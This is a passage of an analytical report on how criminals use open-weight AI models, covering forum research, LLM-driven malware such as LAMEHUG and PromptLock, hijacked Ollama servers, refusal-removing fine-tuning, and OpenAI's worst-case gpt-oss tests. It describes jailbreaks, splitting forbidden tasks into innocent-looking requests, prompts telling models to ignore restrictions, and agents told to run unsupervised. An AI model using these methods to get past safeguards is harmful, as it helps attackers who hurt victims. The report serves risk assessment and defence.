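A criminal who distrusts the sellers can download an open model instead. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found forum users of every skill level looking into this. They wanted to avoid refusals and bans and keep their requests private.

The results mostly disappointed forum members. They put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the performance they wanted, and training time at 3 to 12 months. They admitted that without a large investment the models made a lot up. Most of the advice they exchanged was basic, and they hoped to try fine-tuning later. One participant sold attack tools for a living, so he had the skill and a commercial reason to make self-hosting work. He called it "more of a burden than something productive" and said that commercial models were still useful despite tighter restrictions.

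Some of this disappointment may come from the choice of model. The two altered models that Check Point Research gives as examples both date from 2023. A small, old model runs on cheap hardware but performs poorly. The complaints about cost and quality therefore overlap, since spending more would buy a better model.

Hughes and colleagues studied a longer period. They selected 97,895 AI-related discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts. They read about 3,200 closely, and one researcher went through more than 20,000 others. A later sample extended the study to 10 July 2026.

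Hughes and colleagues found a great deal of curiosity about criminal chatbots but very little use of them. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations in which a chatbot had discussed crime in general terms. They found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products successfully, whether to learn or to build working tools. The people behind one much-publicised chatbot, which also ran on GPT-J, told the forum when they left the market that anyone could do as well or better with a jailbroken ChatGPT.

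Interest in these products fell from early 2024 as forum users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. From late 2024 they grew frustrated with that too, because providers usually fixed a new jailbreak within a week. Some users then moved to open models, where old jailbreaks keep working, but found these models slower, more demanding of hardware and generally much worse. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards were a useful obstacle for beginners, which they call a possibly counter-intuitive result for a paper otherwise critical of the AI industry.

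Criminals have had no shortage of open models without refusals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, including both altered models and models that never had refusal training. Yet only 32 of the 16,106 listings they collected from three criminal forums were relevant. Twenty promoted finished products, and in the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for chatbots like WormGPT.

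The researchers searched for the names of particular models, so their count of 32 would leave out any criminals who used an open model without naming it. Their survey of websites gives another indication of demand. Of 52 web applications that ran on these models, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

### Why mainstream products remain popular

Much of the programming that criminals need looks legitimate. A fraudster needs a website, a script to sort email or a fix for a broken database, and any commercial chatbot will help with these because each request is innocent on its own. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members began adopting Claude in large numbers in January 2026, overwhelmingly for such general work.

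For openly malicious work, beginners could already turn to forums full of ready-made scripts, some for sale and others given away once they have become much less effective. Those scripts have at least worked for somebody, whereas a beginner can't test or repair malware written by a chatbot.

Unit 42, by contrast, argues that criminal chatbots let people with little skill launch attacks that once required experts, and cites scripts that its own staff obtained. In a 2024 study, Lin and colleagues also found that a few services wrote malicious code that ran and escaped detection. These tests show what a chatbot can produce for a specialist who knows what to ask for and can recognise a good answer. Hughes and colleagues studied whether beginners reported any success, which is more relevant to harm, though they relied on what people chose to post.

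Experienced criminals care more about quality, and the commercial models were clearly better. Check Point Research cites figures from a legitimate security-testing project in which leading commercial models reliably wrote exploits that compiled, at about three cents per software flaw. The project's developers said the output of locally run models was often broken. Their commercial models included GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so the comparison may not hold for newer open models.

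A skilled developer did not need a chatbot made for criminals to build VoidLink, a malware framework that Check Point Research exposed in January 2026. Working alone, the developer wrote detailed specifications, as a well-organised software company would, and had a mainstream commercial coding assistant from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, carry them out. The assistant produced more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. Check Point Research estimated that the work would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks.

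Criminals who do run into refusals have other options before self-hosting. Forum users compare providers to find the most lenient, split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, or buy stolen and resold access. Each takes less effort than buying and maintaining suitable hardware.

### What silence on the forums can mean

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums and private channels for its clients, counted more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026 that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes. It believes criminals have finished experimenting in public and now run altered or criminally trained models on their own machines, where defenders cannot see them.

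The 22 million posts do not establish this. They cover every criminal use of AI, from fake identity documents to advertisements for chatbots, and a post about a tool does not prove that anyone used it. Flashpoint also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it recommends buying intelligence from hidden sources in the same report. Its claim that criminals no longer need to talk to one another about AI is hard to reconcile with its claim that they develop most of their AI in closed forums and chat channels.

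The idea behind Flashpoint's view is still reasonable. Forum discussion of self-hosting would die down if it worked well, because successful users would stop asking for help, but also if people had tried it and given up. Hughes and colleagues favour the second explanation because criminal techniques that work have usually produced a trade in guides, tools and paid help, and they found hardly any such trade. That argument is weaker for open models, which people can download free and discuss on legal sites, than for techniques that are difficult to copy.

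Forum research is also weakest on the people who could do most with an open model. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and acknowledge that invitation-only groups and more serious criminals may behave differently. Some communities may have moved to private chat services. Check Point Research says that capable users leave far fewer traces on open forums, and it discovered how VoidLink's developer had worked only because he failed to protect his files. A state intelligence service that runs an open model on its own computers has no reason to disclose it.

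The evidence also ends before or soon after the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. That model came much closer to the leading closed models than any the forum users had complained about. Check Point Research's observations end in February 2026, Flashpoint's on 30 June and those of Hughes and colleagues on 10 July.

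## Open models in malware and on exposed servers

Forum posts contain only what criminals choose to tell each other. Security companies can also look for open models in use by analyzing the malware they find and by checking which model servers on the internet answer requests from strangers. By late 2026 these methods had found many open models but very few confirmed attacks.

### LAMEHUG

In mid-2025, Ukrainian government bodies received emails that appeared to come from a ministry official. The attachment contained malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, named LAMEHUG. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, explained that the program collected basic information about the infected computer, searched the usual folders for office documents, PDFs and text files, and sent them to the attackers.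 CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russia's special services control.

LAMEHUG got the commands for this work by sending short written descriptions of each task to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, and it ran whatever commands came back. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, reported in November 2025 that this was the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. The model ran remotely. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* noted that the program reached it through Hugging Face, which runs open models for its users as well as distributing them. Google thought the attackers had probably stolen the access tokens they used, which work much like API keys.

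The attackers may not have needed an open model. LAMEHUG prompted a model for commands to list a computer's hardware and network settings and to copy documents into a folder, and a closed model would probably have produced them because the requests resemble routine office support. The attackers could also have written the commands into the program, as malware authors have done for decades, although newly generated code is harder for antivirus software to recognise. The case is good evidence that a state group tried the technique on real targets, but it does little to show that an open model gave the group a new ability.

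The arrangement also left the attackers dependent on Hugging Face. Alibaba could not take back the weights, but Hugging Face could cancel the tokens, which would stop any copy of LAMEHUG that relied on them from receiving commands. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes this as a general weakness of malware with built-in keys. Google used the same weakness against PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code, by disabling the accounts and other assets behind it. The attackers behind LAMEHUG would have recovered more easily, because other companies can host Qwen, whereas Google controls who can use Gemini.

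Built-in keys also help defenders find malware. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro described how their team at the security company SentinelOne searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The team found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. A key alone does not make a file malicious, so they also looked for built-in instructions to a language model and used another model to judge the intent of those instructions. This turned up several unknown samples, including MalTerminal, which may be the earliest malware of this kind.

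### PromptLock

In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two new open-weight models, to write its malicious code as it ran. ESET found the samples on VirusTotal and said it had not seen them in a real attack.

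ESET learned two days later that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could direct a ransomware attack without a human operator. The prototype listed a computer's files, picked out sensitive ones, decided whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and wrote a ransom note that named those files.

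Raz and colleagues said they used open models because commercial providers block ransomware-related requests and may suspend the account, and because anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the attack with a downloaded model. Cost mattered little, since they estimated a complete run would cost about $0.70 with a commercial model.

The researchers tried both gpt-oss models on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, with ten different sets of files for each. They divided the attack into separate tasks and worded each one as a legitimate request, without altering the models or using jailbreaks.

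| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files correctly identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs in which the model extracted the files' contents | 90–100%, depending on the machine | 10–40%, depending on the machine |
| Encryption code that matched the intended method | 1 of 8 working versions | All working versions |

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was better at most of the work but often refused to extract private data. Its refusals did little to protect the victim. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the model refused to read the files but then wrote the code that encrypted nine of them, so the refusal only made the ransom note less personal. A copy altered to remove refusals would have read the files as well.

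The experiment began with the program already on the victim's machine, and getting it there is often the hardest part of an attack. The prototype also could not spread to other computers or gain extra privileges. The experiment shows that models available in August 2025 could write and assemble the pieces of a simple ransomware attack, but not that they could have broken into a well-defended company.

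In the university's tests of PromptLock, the "local" model ran on a separate server with two professional graphics cards, and the infected machine sent it requests over a local network. An ordinary victim's computer would struggle to run even the smaller model, which takes up about 14 gigabytes. A criminal who copied the design would probably run the model on their own server. No model provider could then cancel a key or see the requests, so the method that works against LAMEHUG would fail.

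Defenders could still block the malware's connection to the criminal's server. Raz and colleagues recommend limiting which AI services an organisation's computers can reach. If the criminal rented the server, the hosting company could also shut it down. Only malware that carried its own model, or found one already installed on the victim's machine, could work without an outside connection.

### What the server count measured

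Malware could also send its requests to someone else's model server. SentinelOne and Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, investigated how many such servers were available and published their results in SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* in January 2026.

The two companies looked for computers running Ollama, a free program that lets people run open models on their own machines. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Owners can change this to use the model from other devices, and some open it to the whole internet, perhaps without realising. The researchers repeatedly scanned the internet for servers that answered, and recorded which models each offered and what they could do.

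Over 293 days, the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different servers in 130 countries. This total is cumulative, so the servers were not necessarily all open at the same time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once. A core of about 23,000 servers, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. The researchers may also have counted some machines twice, because internet providers sometimes change the addresses of home connections. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes a separate search that identified 10,600 servers with high confidence.

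Most of the models were fairly small, typically with 8 to 14 billion weights, and were usually stored at reduced precision. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the most common families. Models like these can write spam and phishing emails in bulk, but they are far smaller than the leading open models of 2026 and would be much less useful for difficult hacking. SentinelOne was more worried about the 48% of servers whose models could operate other software. A stranger could use one of these models to read its owner's files or act on the owner's systems.

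The researchers found at least 201 servers, roughly one in 870, with ready-made instructions telling the model to ignore its restrictions. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not see the instructions on many servers. The count covers only written instructions, so it does not show how many people were running models with altered weights.

A Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026) reports that the researchers could read the instructions for about a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That is just under 2% of all the models. Nobody knows whether the other three-quarters had similar instructions, or whether people with harmful purposes were more careful to hide theirs.

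The researchers examined how people had set up their servers, but not the requests that passed through them, so none of these figures shows how much of the use was criminal. Someone may remove a model's restrictions to write fiction or engage in sexual role-play, and an open server may belong to a student who has forgotten about it. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that people were using the servers for all kinds of things, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal".

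Reuters reported that criminals could use the servers for spam, phishing and disinformation, but an AI-written summary in OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) stated that hackers were already exploiting thousands of models for such crimes. The entry is from a database of AI incidents, so readers could easily take the statement for a record of actual harm.

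The exposed servers would be difficult to shut down. A cloud company can disconnect a customer's machine, but many of the servers were on home or small business connections, and the researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of them. The model's developer has no control over the servers either. Meta pointed Reuters to its safety tools and guidance for Llama developers, while Microsoft said that before releasing a model, it considers how people might misuse it on exposed servers. Careful server owners may benefit from these measures, but others are unlikely to know about them.

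### Strangers' servers as hacking tools

By 2026 there was direct evidence of people using exposed servers to supply AI models to hacking software. Sysdig, a cloud security company, had introduced the term LLMjacking in 2024 for the theft of access to AI models. Clark (2026) reported in *LLMjacking evolved* that on 12 June 2026 someone connected an automated hacking tool to an exposed model server that Sysdig could monitor, a use of stolen access other than resale.

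The tool used the model to make decisions at each stage of an attack. It identified the software on a target, looked for known flaws, wrote exploits and searched captured files for passwords. Every request included the tool's full instructions for that stage, so Sysdig could reconstruct how it worked. Sysdig also saw the operator add new stages and rewrite old ones during the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours. Three more sessions followed on 14 June with the additions in place.

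However, all the targets were practice systems on private networks, and some of the addresses matched those of a well-known training site for hackers. Clark concluded that the operator's intentions were unclear. The instructions described the work as authorised security testing, which might have been true, though Clark thought they were meant to keep the model cooperative. Clark considered using the server without permission illegal in either case.

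The operator's choice of models suggests that saving money was an important motive. The tool requested seven models by name, including three closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the exposed server could not have provided. It could apparently use both open and closed models, and the operator had pointed it at a free server instead of a paid service. Avoiding refusals may have been another motive, because one of the first models the tool requested was an altered version of Llama.

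Other companies have caught similar activity with decoy servers, which they leave open to attract intruders. Zenity, an AI security company, recorded three operators using its decoys between March and May 2026. Two ran automated tools for testing how easily a system can be broken into, and the third used an AI coding assistant with instructions meant to stop it from refusing requests. Security professionals also use such testing tools, so in these cases the theft of computing power is clearer than any plan to attack someone.

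The intent was much clearer in a case from the summer of 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reported that the security company Symantec had used a decoy to capture the complete instructions for an AI agent. The operators had instructed the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that would generate cryptocurrency for them, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. They had also included a jailbreak for commercial models, since some exposed servers pass requests on to their owner's paid account.

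Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were attempts to find out what was there, use stolen keys or locate exposed settings, so the total is not a count of attacks. The decoy recorded the agent's instructions without carrying them out, so the case shows what the operators intended but not what they achieved elsewhere.

A hijacked server costs the intruder nothing and requires no account that a provider could ban. But it is less private than the intruder's own machine, because the server's owner can read the requests, and the intruder can't easily tell whether that owner is careless or a security company. The server may also disappear at any time or offer only a small model. These drawbacks matter less for sending spam than for a long attack on a well-defended target.

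### Confirmed attacks

Publicly documented attacks that used an open model against real organisations are still rare. One example is LAMEHUG. Google listed five malicious programs with AI-related features in November 2025, and only LAMEHUG both queried a known open model and had appeared in real operations. It queried the model through a hosting company, so it is not an example of a self-hosted model.

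A clearer case of self-hosting came to light on 4 November 2026. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, described a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The targets included banks, universities, military systems and government emergency services. Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services providers, and the theft of medical and other personal data.

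The operator first tried commercial models, which helped build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit flaws. Chinese open-weight models offered as commercial services also refused, and their replies included lectures about the law. AISI got few refusals from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it may have used different models from the operator's, and its tasks were only exercises.

The operator then turned to altered models on local hardware. These did not refuse requests, but Acronis found them less effective, and the available hardware limited them further. The agents produced more information than one person could handle, made frequent mistakes and sometimes invented results. The operator had told them to work without interruption, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their instructions.

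The case supports both sides of the argument about safeguards. Refusals forced the operator to accept worse tools and more work, as the earlier cost illustration would predict, but they did not prevent the campaign, because altered models were available to anyone who could run them. Those models can't be credited with every successful break-in, since the operator also used ready-made testing software and used commercial models to help build the system.

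There may be other cases that investigators cannot recognise. Clark described an intrusion in May 2026 in which an AI agent started from a single software flaw and reached an internal database in four moves. Sysdig could follow what the agent did inside the victim's network, but it could not see the model, which was running elsewhere. A victim's records often look the same whether the attacker used a closed model, a rented open one or a private copy. Acronis could identify the models in the Taiwan case because it gained an unusually complete view of the operator's system.

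Several of the commercial models in that case required proof that the work was legal and refused when the operator provided none. Nobody tested whether a forged letter of authorisation would have changed their answer, and Acronis could not tell.

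## gpt-oss: testing a model at its most dangerous before release

The operator in the Taiwan case got around refusals by switching to altered models. Any developer that publishes weights can expect people to make altered copies of its model. Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained its own altered copies to be as dangerous as it could make them, and used the results in deciding whether to go ahead.

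### Why OpenAI altered its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that this method is flawed because it tests only the version the developer releases. That version's refusal rate is no guide to what the model can do once someone has trained the refusals away.

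An attacker could remove gpt-oss's refusals to expose abilities it already had, or train it further on hacking or biology, which might give it new ones. Someone with no malicious intent could also do the extra training. For example, a security company might train the model to test its clients' networks and then publish the modified model, which criminals could download.

The researchers called their version of this process malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, specialised training data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Expertise may be a bigger obstacle to building one than the cost of computing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the computing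 would cost about $4 million, which the imagined attacker could afford.

OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the framework's "High" level if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. If a copy trained with OpenAI's methods stayed below High, one trained by outsiders probably would too.

### The hacking tests

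The team further trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests reduced refusals to almost zero without harming the model's general abilities. The team then trained one copy further in biology and another in hacking.

The researchers trained the hacking copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program, or takes it apart, to find a hidden piece of text. They gave the copy a command line, standard security tools and a web browser, but blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of the training to use in the final test.

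The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, where success required a chain of steps. In one, the model had to move between the computers of an online shop by exploiting several flaws and leaked passwords. The networks were simpler than a real company's, and the researchers expected a security professional could complete all five.

A professional challenge counted as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. By this measure, the hacking copy scored 3 percentage points below o3, a closed OpenAI model. It did slightly better than the unaltered gpt-oss, but the difference could be chance. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks unaided.

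The extra training achieved little because it addressed problems that gpt-oss mostly didn't have. The unaltered model had never refused a hacking test, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

A real attacker can keep trying, so the researchers estimated how much repetition would help. They fitted their results to this formula:

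pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The exponent α allows for the fact that repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and the smaller α is, the less each extra attempt adds. On this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention.

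### The two comparisons behind the release

OpenAI had already judged o3 well below High for hacking, so it expected a model that scored lower to be below High as well. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in hacking or biology, even after the extra training.

For biology only, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

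| Altered gpt-oss compared with | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 points lower on professional challenges; neither completed a simulated network unaided | Lower on most tests |
| Existing open models | No comparison | Generally higher, but at least one open model came close on most tests |

The biology comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the other open models the same extra training. For hacking, the study did not establish whether gpt-oss offered criminals anything better than the free models they already had. The argument for release on that front was that gpt-oss had low hacking ability in absolute terms.

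That was a reasonable basis in August 2025, when even o3 could not complete the simulated networks. But the comparison with o3 measured only ability, and an equally capable open model would have been riskier because it lacks a provider's safeguards.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR and SecureBio, both nonprofits, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

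METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 suggestions. It worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI restricted the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether the weights should be released. The early results OpenAI shared came from another model, o4-mini.

METR considered six of its recommendations urgent and was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five. The sixth was that OpenAI should state clearly what makes a model High. OpenAI replied that it weighed test results, threats, safeguards and other factors together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them. This was a serious omission because the argument for release depended on gpt-oss staying below High. Outsiders could see that the altered model scored below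 o3 in hacking, but not how close either was to the limit.

### When every step is small

Comparing a new model with existing open ones has a weakness, because the baseline rises with every release. When OpenAI's study began, the main open model for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that an altered gpt-oss generally did better than it on biology tasks. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The planned release then looked like a smaller step, although gpt-oss was no less capable.

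As in the earlier cost illustration, a rule that compares each model only with the best existing open one can allow a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. A fixed ceiling would eventually block a release. Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's best answer to the objection is that its decision did include a ceiling, the High level.

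However, one company's limit on how dangerous a model it will release does not apply to other companies. Once a competitor has released a model above that limit, a developer that held back can argue that releasing its own would add no risk. The argument may be correct, since withholding a second model does little to protect people from the first. The harm comes from all the releases together, which no single developer controls.

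Developers also have some freedom in choosing the baseline. Zhang notes that assessments of marginal risk need a shared point of comparison, which is often hard to establish, and that any baseline soon goes out of date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag between closed and open models at about four months, so a comparison with the best open model in spring may be of little use by autumn.

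### Could outsiders do better?

Others might later make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did in its tests. The company's main defence is that few attackers have training methods as good as its own. The researchers also tried other approaches, including training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose between several next steps. None added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss level with o3.

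The researchers acknowledged gaps in the study. Their training data had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although earlier studies had improved results with more elaborate programs that track progress and divide work between several copies of a model. Reviewers recommended better tooling in all the tests, but OpenAI made only part of this change because it expected little gain. The model card describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds on the model's ability, which is hard to reconcile with calling the study a worst case.

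This is partly a limit of testing in general. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Better tools can also make a model more useful to an attacker without changing its weights. A surrounding program can partly correct some of the faults that held gpt-oss back, such as poor time management. PromptLock, the university ransomware prototype, did this by giving unaltered gpt-oss models one small task at a time. Its job was easier than attacking OpenAI's simulated networks, but it achieved more with the models than their scores on those networks would suggest.

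A developer can repeat its tests when better tools appear, but by then it cannot withdraw an open model.

### What has happened since

OpenAI expected the release to add little risk. The public evidence is consistent with that but too limited to confirm it, since investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. Closed models have advanced quickly. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical" for hacking, the level above High. Thirteen months earlier, OpenAI had considered its best released models well below High. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

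If open models stay about four months behind in hacking, one could match Astra around the start of 2027. This estimate is crude because the four-month lag is an average across many abilities, and it does not cover small models. Open models vary widely in size, and GLM-5.2 has more than six times as many weights as gpt-oss-120b.

Astra also means that a repeat of the 2025 test, comparing an open model with the best closed model available, would set a much weaker standard. Scoring below o3 was reassuring because o3 was itself below High. An open model could now score below Astra and still be well above High.

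Published repeats of OpenAI's test are hard to find. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and had not answered a journalist's questions, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested an altered copy of the model. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the real risks of open models. Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still don't compare new models systematically with what is already available.

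The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai includes considerably more precautions than Z.ai disclosed for GLM-5.2. Under the framework, developers must test a model under malicious fine-tuning before release, and should give auditors full access to the weights. They should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the model's training, tools or form of release. They should also set lower danger thresholds than for closed models, and release the weights in full only if the risk from altered copies is acceptable too. For intermediate risks, the framework recommends restricted or staged release, as Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3.

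To address the rising baseline, the framework calls for developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of past releases should change their threshold. But it also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed ones, and models well below them need only simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, an open model whose ability hasn't changed could qualify for lighter testing, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal. The framework's fixed red lines, which require a developer to suspend a release whatever else is available, guard against this only if developers test thoroughly enough to know when a model has crossed one.

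## GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: how far open models trail closed ones in hacking

The capability lag is the time an open model takes to match a closed one. How soon an open model might match OpenAI's Astra depends on this lag. Defenders with early access to closed models can use the lag to prepare. In 2026, most estimates of the lag in hacking were between four and seven months.

### How to measure a lag

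The simplest way to measure the lag is to give open and closed models the same tasks, find the closed model whose score is closest to the open model's, and count the months between their release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If it does about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, the lag is four months.

The comparison is harder when the models have not all taken the same tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, gets round this with a statistical method that psychologists developed for examinations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

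*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here *p* is the chance that a model completes a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all its results. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model completes a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher would complete it about 91% of the time. CAISI plots the ratings against release dates and fits a straight line through the American models that set a record when they came out.

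A lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability grows. Suppose closed models improve by 40 points a month and the best open model is 200 points behind. The lag is five months. If closed models speed up to 80 points a month and the open model falls 320 points behind, the lag is only four months. (These numbers are invented.)

GLM-5.2 was fairly close behind closed models in time but far behind in ability. Anthropic had already given Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI tested both models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task uses a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points per task, starting with reaching the flawed code and ending with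 arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%.

### AISI's study of July 2026

The UK's AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding flaws, writing exploits or figuring out how a finished program works. Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

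The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

| Open model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Closest closed model on the network |
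|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2, the best open model of the time, better than it fits DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's did worse on the network than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the leaders. The earlier figure comes from internal tests, so it is harder for outsiders to judge how much the lag has narrowed.

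GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the network as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker because better tools or a human operator can partly make up for poor planning.

Refusals hardly slowed the work, and the open models were also cheaper than the closed ones. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models elsewhere. Someone using their own machines would pay a different amount.

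The simulated networks had no active defenders or security software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore overstate what the models could do to a well-defended company. These conditions affect the estimated lag less, because open and closed models both faced them. AISI placed less weight on the network results because it had only a few simulated networks. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

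Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026. GLM-5.2 was level with models from before those advances, and AISI said its study's results could not predict whether open models would repeat the advances.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 independently and also found it closest to Opus 4.6 in hacking, again a lag of four months. In overall ability, CAISI rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2.

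CAISI also examined GLM-5.2's refusals more closely than AISI had. It sent 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. It never refused on ten of the ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a criminal purpose. This may help to explain why Chinese models lectured the Taiwan operator about the law while government testers met so few refusals. The operator was attacking real organisations, whereas the testers' tasks did not mention a victim.

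Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came next. The company launched it as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment appeared on 23 July, before that deadline. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
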